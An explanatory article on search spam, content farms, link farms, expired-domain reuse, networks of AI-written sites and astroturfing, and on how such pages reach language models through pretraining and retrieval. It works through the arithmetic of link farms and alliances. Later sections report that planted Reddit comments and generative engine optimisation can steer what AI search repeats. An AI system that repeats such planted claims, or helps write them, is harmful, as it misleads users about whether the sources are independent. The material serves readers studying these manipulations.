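# Search spam, astroturfing and AI-written pages: effects on web search and on AI training data

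## How do search engines and language models use the public web?

Search spam is web content published mainly to rank high in search results, and it offers readers little. The motive is usually money. Anyone can publish a page, most searchers look only at the first few results, and a site can earn money from visitors through advertising or sales commissions. Two related practices are content farming, the mass production of cheap pages aimed at common searches, and astroturfing, in which paid or coordinated posters pose as ordinary people with an opinion. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have widened the reach of this material because companies train them largely on web text and many chatbots search the web before they answer. The models can also write such pages at very little cost.

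One invented example is a page titled "Best Garden Hose", a listicle (an article written as a list) that ranks ten hoses, none of which the page's owner has tested. Each hose has an affiliate link, which leads to a shop that pays the site a commission on sales or clicks.

### From web page to search result

A page can't earn anything until a search engine finds it. In its guide for site owners, Google divides its search engine's work into crawling, indexing and serving results, and warns that some pages don't make it through every stage.

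No central register of web pages exists, so search engines find pages with programs called crawlers, which revisit known pages, follow links from them to new ones and download what they find. A site's owner can help crawlers by submitting a list of the site's pages, called a sitemap. Google does not accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher. Owners can also ask crawlers to stay out, using a file called robots.txt.

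The engine then indexes the page. It analyses the text, title and images and stores the result in a database that, much like the index of a book, links each word to the pages that contain it. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so forty copies of the hose article on different sites would not normally fill forty places in the results. Google does not promise to index every page, and it gives low quality as one reason for leaving a page out.

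When someone types "best garden hose", the search engine finds pages that contain those words and scores how well each one matches. The classic scoring formula, BM25 ("best matching"), adds up points for each query word in the page. A word that few pages contain, such as "hose", is worth more than a common one such as "best", and a mention in a short page counts for more than a mention in a long one. Repeating a word adds points too, but each repetition adds less than the one before. If a word occurs *f* times in a page of average length, the page gets the fraction *f*/(*f* + *k*) of the maximum points for that word, where *k* is a constant that the engine's designers choose. With *k* = 1, one mention gets half of the maximum, three get three quarters, nine get nine tenths, and even two hundred get slightly less than all of it, so crude repetition helps a page little. However, BM25 scores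 a page only on its words, which the page's owner chooses.

Thousands of pages may match the query about equally well. To put them in order, an engine uses signals, which are measurable features of a page, of its surroundings or of how people interact with it. Much of the public detail about Google's signals comes from the US government's antitrust case over the company's search business, where notes on two calls with Google engineers became exhibits. According to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google's traditional ranking was in the style of BM25, and the present system uses more than a hundred raw signals. In the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), the other engineer named three signals as fundamental: the links that point to a page, the words on it, and clicks, historically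 a measure of how long a user stayed on the page before returning to the results.

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) presented Google as a prototype search engine that makes heavy use of the web's link structure. Its link-based measure, PageRank, still feeds a score for the quality of pages. That score depends more on the site than on the query, and Kim called it hugely important. Google also uses click data, through a system named Navboost, which counts how often users chose a given page for a given query over the latest 13 months. The court's opinion, excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, also mentions data on how long a user hovers over a link and how quickly the user returns from a page.

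Google's newer signals come from machine learning. One of them, RankEmbed, converts the query and the page into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then compares the lists. A page about "watering equipment" could therefore match a search for hoses. RankEmbed is fast and works well on common queries, but can do poorly on rare ones. Most of the other signals are formulas that engineers tune by hand so they can see what went wrong when a ranking looks bad.

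According to the notes on the Nayak call, Google builds its broad scores by adding up the logarithms of raw signals, and it designs each signal so that its effect on rank always runs in the same direction. For a signal that is a simple count, growth from 10 to 100 would then add as much as growth from 100 to 1,000. The exhibits do not disclose the weights, but a site owner who guesses what a signal measures still knows whether to increase or decrease it.

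### Why signals lose their value

Someone who searches for a garden hose wants one that lasts, or at least sound advice on choosing it. No signal measures whether the results meet that need. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, point out that search engines can rarely observe what searchers intend or what they think of the results, and must infer both from queries, clicks and abandoned searches. The best judge would be a person who had the question and knows the subject. Such judgements are expensive. A single round of TREC, a long-running series of public tests for search systems, can occupy six contractors for two to four weeks and typically covers a few dozen queries. Companies and researchers therefore rely on hired raters, and increasingly on language models, to judge results for other people's searches.

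Even careful tests of search methods can mislead. Link data helps a great deal in real web search, but in the early years of TREC's web track, several teams concluded that it was of no help or did harm. Thomas and colleagues explain that the test tasks did not resemble what people do on the web.

Clicks are also an imperfect signal. A visitor who leaves the hose page after five seconds may have found it worthless, or may have found the answer in the first line. Nayak described an early Google signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often users clicked it. The first result for "currency conversion" got clicks partly because it was first, so the signal would have kept it there even if the second result was better. An engineer then devised a version that corrected for position. According to the US Department of Justice's notes on that call, Google avoids simply predicting clicks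 because people can easily manipulate them and because they are a poor measure of a good experience.

A proxy can work well as long as it tracks what it stands for, but problems start when money depends on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) applies this to pages like the invented one, arguing that because relevance is an imperfect measure, sites that live on commissions optimise their rank instead of paying for good reviews. Such a site can add "we tested" to a heading for free instead of paying to test ten hoses for a summer.

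The keywords tag, for example, is a field in a page's code, invisible to ordinary visitors, where the owner can list what the page is about. An honest list would help a search engine, but owners stuffed the field with words unrelated to their pages, and Google (2009) explained that it had ignored the tag for years for this reason. As engines adopted other signals, spammers manipulated those too. According to Castillo and Davison's *Adversarial Web Search* (2011), spammers first manipulated the words and addresses of pages, then built networks of pages that linked to one another once engines began to count links, then placed links in forums and wikis that anyone could edit. Castillo and Davison say that, because spammers did not know the ranking formulas, their best strategy was to game any signal they believed an engine might use.

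Goodhart's law implies that ranking signals become less reliable once people target them, but not how quickly, and some hold up better than others. Anyone can fill in a keywords tag, but a link from a newspaper with no stake in the hose trade is hard to get by fraud. Pressure to raise a signal can also do good. Google told site developers that it would rank sites with mobile versions highly in searches made on phones, and an owner who responds by making a page readable on a small screen has improved the page. A signal decays when people can raise it without making the page more useful. Google retires signals whose value fades as the web changes, so the signals a spammer faces this year may differ from last year's.

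### Where honest optimisation ends

Search-engine optimisation, or SEO, means shaping a page or its surroundings so that search engines rank it higher. Giving the hose page a plain title and describing its pictures in text is SEO, and nobody objects to it. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate by Lewandowski and colleagues, based on 41 measures of optimisation, that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO. Optimisation makes good pages easier to find but can raise the ranking of weak ones just as well, so readers can tell very little about a page's quality from whether it uses SEO.

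Search spam uses deception or worthless content to raise a page's rank in search results. For example, a shop owner might publish the same article about hoses two hundred times, with a different town in each title and every copy leading to the same shop. Google's spam policies forbid this, along with hidden text, links bought to improve rank, and mass-produced content whose main purpose is to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created". The current policies also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google's results.

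Castillo and Davison quote a test that Alan Perkins proposed in 2001 for deciding which actions are acceptable. An action passes if people would still do it in a world without search engines, or if a search engine has given written permission for it. A plain page title meets the first condition. A sitemap meets only the second, since there would be little reason to make one without search engines. The test is useful, but its second condition lets search companies decide what is acceptable, and the results can look odd. For example, Google allows a paid link if the page's code marks it as sponsored, so that it passes on no ranking credit, but treats the same link as spam without the mark. Castillo and Davison also found only moderate overlap between the public guidelines of different engines. Several of Google's rules depend on the main purpose of a page, which an outsider has to infer.

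Castillo and Davison treat spam and poor quality as separate scales that tend to go together. A dull page written in good faith is not spam. Respectable companies can also break the rules, as Google evidently thought BMW and Ricoh had when it temporarily removed their German sites from its index in 2006.

A content farm is a site or group of sites that produces many cheap pages aimed at search queries and earns from advertising or commissions. Kim recalled farms that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic, a problem serious enough that Google set up a page-quality team around 2008. The category has no clear boundary. Bevendorff and colleagues tried to separate farms, which publish low-effort product lists with some superficial editorial content, from review spam, which has no genuine editorial content. Two of the researchers classified the leading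 sites independently and disagreed in five cases over whether a site was a farm or spam, and in seven over whether it was a farm or a magazine.

Astroturfing is coordinated or paid posting presented as the independent opinion of ordinary people. For example, the maker of one of the ten hoses might pay thirty people to praise it on gardening forums while posing as satisfied customers with no tie to the company. The posts mislead readers about who is speaking and why, even if they contain no link and say nothing false about the hose. Search spam targets a ranking program and astroturfing targets human readers, but one post can target both. Castillo and Davison noted that once search engines treat crowd behaviour as a signal, spammers can pose as members of the crowd.

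### Two routes from a web page to a language model

A language model writes one word at a time, calculating how likely each possible next word is given the text so far and choosing one on that basis. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways web pages get into a model's answers.

The first is pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Many datasets start from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages. Developers remove some of the text with quality filters and train the model on the rest. At each step, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's billions of parameters. The model can then run without the original page. What it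 learned from the page is spread across its parameters, though it can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word.

Removing a page from the web after training does not change the finished model. Sadeddine and colleagues describe how a model may repeat a person's details even after that person has withdrawn them from the web. Researchers are looking for ways to edit particular facts out of a trained model, but without such edits, what a page contributed in pretraining lasts as long as the model stays in use.

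The other route is retrieval, which happens when somebody asks a question. The system searches for matching pages, adds their text to the question, and has the model write an answer based on them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and AI search is built on it. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so a page has an effect only while the search finds it, and ranking matters again. According to the notes on the Nayak call, a fast version of Google's search supplies pages on which the Gemini app can base its responses.

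Suppose the hose page goes online in January and names an invented brand, Verdano, as the best hose. By February, a search engine has indexed the page and ranks it fourth. When someone asks an AI search service which hose to buy, the service retrieves the page along with a handful of others and recommends Verdano, perhaps with a link to the page. In April, the search engine demotes the site. If the service no longer retrieves the page, the page stops influencing its answers through retrieval.

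Meanwhile, in March, a crawler has copied the page into an archive that a developer uses for training. If the page passes the filters, training on it makes the model very slightly more likely to produce the word "Verdano" after a phrase such as "the best garden hose is". One page among billions would normally have no noticeable effect, but thousands of pages repeating the claim might. The developer releases the new model in the autumn, by which time the owner may have taken the site down. If a user then asks about hoses with web search switched off, the model could still mention Verdano, without a link to any source. Outsiders would struggle to check where the name came from, because developers rarely publish full details of their training text.

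The two routes also benefit different people. The owner of the hose page earns money when a reader clicks through to a shop, and Sadeddine and colleagues warn that people who get their answer from a language model may stop visiting its source pages. The owner might even prefer to block AI crawlers through robots.txt, as some publishers already do. The maker of the Verdano hose only needs the answer to name the brand, whether or not anyone visits a page.

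## How do content farms and ranking manipulation push weak pages upward?

An owner who cares only about money will publish a page if they expect it to earn more than it costs. Suppose the garden hose page earns half a cent per visit on average. It needs 2,000 visits to break even if a freelance writer charges 10 dollars for the article, but only two if a language model writes it for one cent.

A low cost per page matters even more when the owner can't predict which pages will succeed. Suppose one page in a thousand gets 5,000 visits and the others get none, so that the thousand pages earn 25 dollars in total. At 10 dollars each, they would cost 10,000 dollars, and nobody would publish them. At one cent each, they cost 10 dollars and leave a profit of 15. Checking the facts on a page would cost far more than writing it and earn nothing unless it brought in more visitors.

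Real pages cost more than one cent to produce if they have pictures. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, calculated the costs of a network of more than 200 sites whose operators had left their production settings visible in the sites' code. The network, which the researchers named AutoBait, publishes slide shows with AI-generated images at about 4 cents a slide, so even the longest articles, with 56 slides, cost less than $2.25. Each slide can hold eight banner advertisements, so an article of that length has room for 448, and they change every few seconds. The researchers work for DoubleVerify, a company that sells advertisers a tool for avoiding such sites, and they published no figures for what the network earned. The slide shows seem to be aimed more at people scrolling through a feed than at searchers, but a page written for searchers costs much the same to produce.

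### Demand Media and the Panda update

Content farms existed long before language models, and back then they had to pay human writers and still make a profit. The best-known was Demand Media, which launched in 2006 and owned the how-to site eHow. For *In Demand* (2010), a Columbia Journalism Review article, the reporter Nicholas Spangler spent about forty hours writing for the company. By then, Demand had more than two million articles and videos online and was adding over 5,000 a day. Writers could usually choose from around 270,000 topics, most of which paid between $3 and $15.

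Demand Media earned $11.81 per thousand page views in the first half of 2010, according to Vator's *Demand Media files for IPO* (2010). At that rate, an article whose writer was paid $10 would earn that back after roughly 850 views. Demand projected that every dollar it had spent on written content in one quarter of 2008 would eventually return $1.58. The company still lost $22 million in 2009.

Demand used software to choose its topics. Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* describes how one algorithm picked out promising search terms, and a second identified what people wanted to know about each term and how much advertising revenue similar titles had brought in. Demand had learned that titles with "best" or "how to" did well and that those with "history of" did badly. The software estimated each proposed topic's "lifetime value", the money Demand expected an article on it to earn,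 so the company could compare that figure with the article's price before anyone wrote it.

Many of the topics were very obscure. Spangler's assignments included instructions for setting up a pony ride without ponies. Such topics attract content farms because a newspaper would never commission the articles, so few pages compete for those searches. An article that contains the searcher's exact words can then rank high even if it is poor, and the search engine has few past clicks to show that readers dislike it. Each obscure search brings few visitors, but there are a great many such searches, which marketers collectively call the long tail.

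The writer Clay Shirky told Spangler that Demand would eventually run out of questions it could answer at a profit. How soon that happens depends on how much each page costs to produce. In the invented case, where each visit earns half a cent, a $3 article on an obscure question needs 600 visits to break even, and few such questions would bring that many. If the page cost one cent, it would be profitable even if only three people ever asked the question.

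Payment by the piece rewarded speed. Spangler's first article, about the medicinal uses of a plant, took three hours and earned $15. Spangler consulted no doctors and relied largely on a study sponsored by a drug company. Spangler then looked for easier topics and did less research, and earned $360 for forty hours of work. Hayley Harrison, another Demand writer, had published around 7,000 pieces and could earn $60 an hour, and Spangler found Harrison's articles concise and easy to understand. A farm's articles can be useful, but its owner has little reason to pay for more quality than a page needs to attract visitors.

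Demand Media depended heavily on Google for both visitors and advertising. CBS News calculated in *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* that Google advertising supplied just under $30 million of the company's $114 million revenue in the first half of 2010, and more than half of what it made from content.

On February 24, 2011, Google announced a ranking change, later known as Panda, that demoted sites with copied or unhelpful content. The change noticeably altered results for 11.8% of queries, at first only in the United States, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). As a check, Google compared the demoted sites with those that people had blocked using a Chrome extension, and found that the change addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. Google made the comparison itself, but it had not used the blocking data to design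 the change, so the overlap is some evidence that Panda demoted sites that searchers disliked. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported a smaller effect in other languages, typically on 6–9% of queries.

Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011) reported that after Panda, Demand Media's visits from search fell by 20% and eHow's page views by 12%. By November, the company's shares had lost nearly 69% of their value since it went public in January. According to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*, eHow's US visitors fell by about a third, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013. The March peak came after Panda's first release, so that release cannot account for the whole decline. Google made further changes in the following months.

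Losing a third of its visits is serious for a farm that pays its writers. If revenue falls in line with visits, its return drops from $1.58 to about $1.05 per dollar spent. A page that cost one cent to make and now gets six or seven visits instead of ten still earns about three times its cost. Demoting weak pages therefore deters the owners of cheap AI-written pages much less than it deterred Demand, unless the search engine removes nearly all of their visitors.

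### How links raise a page's score

An owner can also increase visits by manipulating the signals that search engines use, and links have been a target since engines began to count them. PageRank, the measure that Brin and Page used in their prototype, gives a page a higher score if many pages link to it, especially if those pages have high scores themselves. *Ranking pages and the topology of the web* (2011) compares a link to a weighted vote. In its usual form, the score of a page *p* is

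PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × sum of PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

Here *N* is the number of pages on the web, and the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. Each of those pages divides its vote equally among its *L*(*q*) links. The constant *d* is usually 0.85.

The PageRank formula describes someone who surfs the web at random. At each step, the surfer follows a link on the current page with probability *d*, and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. If every page has at least one link, a page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it in the long run.

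Because of the random jumps, every page gets a base score of *b* = (1 − *d*)/*N*, even if no other page links to it. This score is tiny, but pages are easy to make, so a spammer can build a link farm, a large group of pages that all link to a single page.

Suppose a farm has 100 pages. No outside pages link to them, and each has one link, to the hose page. Each farm page then has a score of *b* and passes on 0.85*b*. The hose page gets its own base score plus a hundred of these votes:

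*b* + 100 × 0.85*b* = 86*b*

The spammer can do better by having the hose page link back to the farm pages and to nothing else. Call the hose page's score *T* and each farm page's score *F*. The hose page now divides its vote among a hundred links, so

*F* = *b* + 0.85*T*/100

*T* = *b* + 100 × 0.85*F* = 86*b* + 0.7225*T*

Solving for *T* gives 86*b*/0.2775, or about 310*b*. The score more than triples because the random surfer, after reaching the hose page, goes back and forth between it and the farm pages until a random jump. If every page on the web has at least one link, the average score is 1/*N*, which is about 6.7*b*. A hose page with no links from outside the farm would therefore score about 46 times the average.

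*An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (2011) proves that pages working together to raise a target's PageRank do best if each links directly to the target and to nothing else. Spammers may prefer to hide the connection, but this reduces the gain. If the hundred farm pages linked to an intermediate page, and only that page linked to the hose page, the hose page would get about 74*b* instead of 86*b*.

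Spammers can also cooperate. *Link Spam Alliances*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, shows that connecting several farms can improve every participant's ranking. Suppose two spammers have a hundred farm pages each, and their two target pages link only to each other. Each target's score is then 86*b* plus 0.85 times the other's, or about 573*b*. Each target would score 310*b* if the spammers worked alone.

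A single link from an established page can raise a page's score more than a whole farm can. If a page with a score of 10,000*b* has twenty links and one of them leads to the hose page, that link adds 425*b*, as much as links from 500 isolated farm pages. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) distinguishes boosting pages, which the spammer controls, from hijacked pages, which belong to someone else but which the spammer can partly change, such as a blog that lets anyone post comments. Spammers can also send a site visits that falsely appear to come from their own page. If the site publishes a log of where its visitors came from, the log will include a link to the spammer's page.

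A crude farm like the one in the calculation would do little to raise a page's ranking today. A search engine counts links only from pages it has indexed, and it may not index pages with no useful content. The pattern is also easy to spot, because a hundred pages that all link to one site and get no links from elsewhere are unlikely to have independent owners. In April 2012, Google released an update called Penguin, aimed at sites that manipulated links, and estimated that it affected about 3.1% of English queries.

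Engines can also change the formula so that new pages no longer start with a vote. In a variant called TrustRank, the random surfer jumps only to pages on a list that people have checked. A farm page with no links from the trusted part of the web has a base score of zero, and multiplying that score still gives zero. *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (2012) compares how far TrustRank and a related method, MaxRank, lower pages' scores relative to ordinary PageRank. The notes on the US Department of Justice's call with Kim describe Google's present PageRank in similar terms, as a measure of distance from a known good source. Google also combines PageRank with many other signals, so even a farm that escaped detection and multiplied a page's score by 310 would multiply its visits by far less.

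### Borrowed reputations

If links count only when they come from trusted sites, a spammer must control such a site or get help from one. The simplest way is to pay for links. Paid link networks connect site owners who want to rank higher with owners willing to place links on their pages. A paid link looks the same to a crawler as one an editor chose freely, unless the seller marks it as an advertisement or the network leaves a recognisable pattern.

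Spammers can also take over a site's old address. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it, and links from other sites continue to point there. If a gardening club closed and let its domain lapse, the hose page's owner could register the name and publish the page there. A search engine that missed the change would treat old links to the club as votes for the hose page. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that many of AutoBait's domains had once held legitimate sites, including one that had belonged to a financial blogger who had died.

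*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives some idea of how common such reuse is. The researchers looked for websites whose informational text comes mostly from language models, with little human input. They ran an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, on 15 pages from each site and combined the scores. In tests, the method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites, but it misses many sites written by the newest models.

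In the results of 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, He and Govindan found 2,470 sites written mainly by AI, of which 1,669 had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a fifth of these older sites had previously been almost empty. Another 14% had once had content, but the archive had recorded nothing on them from 2020 to 2022. For sites not written mainly by AI, the corresponding shares were 1.6% and 4.2%. One revived address, CGS.org, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. These figures don't measure how many of the new owners wanted the old links, and some may have just liked the name. The remaining two thirds of the older sites fit neither pattern, and many of them seem to have switched from human writers to AI without a break.

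Sometimes a buyer acquires a whole publication, or at least its name. According to *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of her reporting for WIRED, one entrepreneur in Serbia runs more than 2,000 taken-over sites, including that of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily. In September, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that Brown Brothers Media, which buys ailing news sites and publishes AI content on them, had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after an investigation by the magazine Futurism.

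The owner of a weak page can also rent part of a trusted site. Google's score for page quality depends largely on the site, so a new page on a respected newspaper's domain starts with an advantage over the same page on an unknown domain. The hose page's owner could pay the newspaper for a "Reviews" section, post the page about the ten untested hoses there and keep the commissions. The newspaper gets rent for very little work, and its readers may assume that its journalists tested the hoses.

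Google calls this site reputation abuse. In January 2024, when Google's rules still allowed it, the search-optimisation specialist Lily Ray told Confino that "SEO parasites" were exploiting big publishers this way (*It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen*, 2024). Google announced policies against the practice in March 2024, along with others on expired domains and mass-produced pages (Rijo, *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, 2026).

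Spammers can sometimes use a site's reputation for free. Google changed its rankings in 2023 to favour posts by ordinary users, and Ray said spammers responded by placing links on Reddit, LinkedIn and Google Docs. Ray's account is a professional's impression of the results, not based on measurements, but the incentive is clear, because a spammer doesn't need a reputable site of their own when a search engine promotes one where anyone can post. The site's owner may not know about the spam. In one case Ray publicised, shady content appeared at a Harvard University web address, and Google thought the university was probably unaware of it.

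### Networks of AI-written sites

Language models made it cheap to use these methods on a large scale. In November 2023, the marketer Jake Ward described using AI to publish about 1,800 articles for a startup, Causal, on the same topics as an established site of spreadsheet tutorials. By Ward's count, the project had drawn 3.6 million visits, or about 2,000 per article. In the invented case, that would be enough to cover a cost of 10 dollars per article. But according to figures that Rijo cites, Causal's traffic fell by more than two thirds between early October and mid-December. Ward's public description may have hastened the fall by drawing attention to the scheme.

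The most widely cited count of AI-written news sites comes from NewsGuard, a company that assesses the reliability of news sources. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues identified 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages as of March 2026. A site counts only if it publishes a substantial amount of AI content with little human oversight, doesn't disclose that the content is AI-generated, and looks to an average reader like the work of human journalists.

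Many of the sites depend on programmatic advertising, in which software places advertisements on pages automatically, so a company may not know which sites it is paying. For example, a site named "News 24" published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship, and NewsGuard (2026) found advertisements for Expedia and AT&T next to the story. Money isn't always the motive, though. NewsGuard attributes 358 of the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

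NewsGuard also reported that its count had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,006 in twelve months means adding an average of about 125 sites a month, so the recent rate is much higher. Part of the increase may be due to better detection, because NewsGuard had just started using an automated detector from Pangram Labs. NewsGuard sells its list of these sites to advertisers, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

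Even so, its count is probably far too low. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 AI-written news sites in French alone. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them, an average of at least 25 sites each. Manach had earlier told Press Gazette, in *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*, that the operators were largely search-optimisation experts. They made money either from advertising, by getting articles into Google's Discover feed, or from links that raised the rank of other sites.

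He and Govindan found similar businesses well beyond news. They compared 10,070 AI-written sites, found through Common Crawl and Bing, with a random sample of other sites. Among the sites from Common Crawl, about 80% of the AI-written ones had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 60% of the others. The sites from Bing's results showed no such gap. Many of the AI-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that had filled their websites with AI text. These businesses sell real services, so it would be wrong to count every such site as a content farm.

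The AI-written sites also made less effort to bring readers back. Only 3.1% had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of the other sites, and they were also less likely to use newsletter tools. They relied more on AdSense, Google's advertising service for website owners, and less on advertising networks that accept only high-quality sites. He and Govindan conclude that AI-written sites tend to earn their money from one-off visits. A site that depends on search traffic has few regular readers to lose by publishing bad articles, so it can keep earning money from them as long as it keeps its rank.

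The researchers looked for sites with a common owner by checking for shared AdSense IDs, since sites with the same ID send their advertising revenue to the same account. Among the AI-written sites that had an ID, 17.3% shared it with another site, about twice the rate for other sites. The true share with a common owner is probably higher, because an owner can open several accounts or earn money in other ways.

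The largest group consisted of 18 sites under one AdSense account. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and more than 290,000 in total. That many posts would cost $2.9 million at $10 each, but only $2,900 at the one-cent price in the hypothetical example, where two visits per post would cover the cost.

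Another group, of 32 identical-looking sites, had no advertisements or affiliate links. Each site had general articles on a subject such as jewellery or science, and small details in the code confirmed that they all used the same software. All 32 link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose members pay for links to boost their search rankings. The articles are probably there to make the links look natural, and the owner's income would come from the sites that receive them. Spreading the links over 32 domains with different subjects makes the scheme harder to spot than a hundred bare pages pointing at one target, although the identical code still made it detectable. The buyers evidently expect the links to raise their rankings, but He and Govindan did not measure whether they did.

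## How does coordinated posting pass for independent opinion?

A link from one of those 32 sites is worth buying only if it looks as though an unconnected site owner freely chose to add it. Astroturfing similarly makes coordinated opinions look independent. More readers will take notice if ten customers praise the Verdano hose on a gardening forum than if its maker praises it on the company's own website, so the maker may invent the customers and write their posts.

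### Ten comments from one person

Suppose a shopper thinks the hose is as likely to be good as bad. Of its genuine owners, 80% would praise it if it were good, and 40% would praise it if it were bad. A favourable comment is twice as likely if the hose is good, so reading one raises the odds that it is good from 1:1 to 2:1. Each further favourable comment from an independent owner doubles the odds again. After ten favourable comments and no unfavourable ones, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the shopper can be 99.9% sure the hose is good.

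Now suppose one person runs all ten accounts. If that person is a genuine owner, the shopper has read one opinion ten times, and the odds should be 2:1. If the person works for the manufacturer, the comments would have appeared however bad the hose was, so they are no evidence and the odds should stay at 1:1.

Usually the shopper doesn't know who runs the accounts. If *s* is the probability that the manufacturer runs all ten, the odds that the hose is good become

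[*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.8¹⁰] / [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.4¹⁰]

With *s* at 1%, the ratio is about 11.5 to 1. With *s* at 10%, it is just under 2 to 1, so the ten comments together provide about as much evidence as one comment from a known owner. The ratio falls so steeply because ten genuine owners of a bad hose would all praise it only about once in 10,000 times, so unanimous praise for a bad hose almost certainly comes from the manufacturer.

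Adding more accounts would not help an astroturfer. With the same 10% suspicion, twenty favourable comments give odds of only 1.1 to 1, because even a good hose would rarely please twenty owners in a row. The astroturfer therefore gains more by making the accounts look unrelated and mixing in some mild criticism.

Ranking systems also add up votes that may not be independent. PageRank sums links and Navboost counts clicks, and neither total shows whether one person produced them. AI search has a similar weakness. If it retrieves five pages that recommend Verdano, their text may not reveal that one agency wrote all five. This matters to sellers of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of shaping or placing web content so that AI search cites it or repeats its claims. In an investigation by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which Huanqiu published as text, one seller used the same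 reasoning as the shopper in a sales pitch, saying that a model compares information from several sources and then naturally puts the client first.

### Why forums became a target

Forums attracted marketers because people searching the web went there to avoid marketing. Vijeh's *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* describes how people commonly add "reddit" to a Google search for a product, assuming that a stranger on a knife forum, for example, has no reason to lie about the product. Reddit is a collection of forums, called subreddits, where people post under pseudonyms, vote posts up or down, and rely on unpaid moderators to enforce the rules.

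The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* reports that Google responded to the habit by linking to Reddit prominently. Google told The Verge that it gives Reddit no special preference in its rankings. Both statements could be true, because the 2023 ranking change favoured posts by ordinary users in general, and Reddit has many of them.

AI search then gave marketers another reason to post on Reddit. The search analytics company Semrush found that in May 2026 Reddit was the most-cited site across ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Mode. Some SEO specialists told The Verge that a mention of a brand can now be enough, even without a link to its site. A Cornell experiment described in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* suggests that planted comments can alter AI answers. Reddit also licenses its posts to OpenAI and Google.

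Estimates of how often AI search cites Reddit vary widely. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) gives 5.5% of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, while PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* gives 21%. The share can also change quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026. Promptwatch, the company that measured the fall, could not rule out a fault in its data collection. It found smaller declines at Google, of 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode. If the figures are right, a company that had paid for Reddit posts to reach ChatGPT's users lost most of that audience within weeks, though people searching on Google could still find the posts.

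### Covert marketing on Reddit

The practice is older than the interest in AI search. In 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described companies that tried to rank high on Google by buying Reddit accounts and using AI to write replies there. Reddit users had found that a post could appear near the top of Google's results within minutes.

Agencies rarely describe such work in public, but in November 2025 Trap Plan, which markets video games, published a case study about promoting *War Robots: Frontiers*. According to Kotaku's *Company Used Fake Reddit Posts To Advertise Game, Then Deleted The Evidence*, the agency had used several accounts to write more than 40 posts in different subreddits, some written as if by a player who had just discovered the game. The agency's chief executive wrote that most players "didn't even realize they were part of a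 marketing effort". The agency soon deleted the case study. It then told Kotaku that it had used no bots or fake accounts, and that the game's maker had neither commissioned nor approved the posts.

Trap Plan's staff had played the game and recorded their own footage, so the posts were not pure invention, but the posts hid from readers that an agency was behind them. Whether they count as astroturfing depends on the definition, and *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) notes that the term's boundaries are broad and poorly defined.

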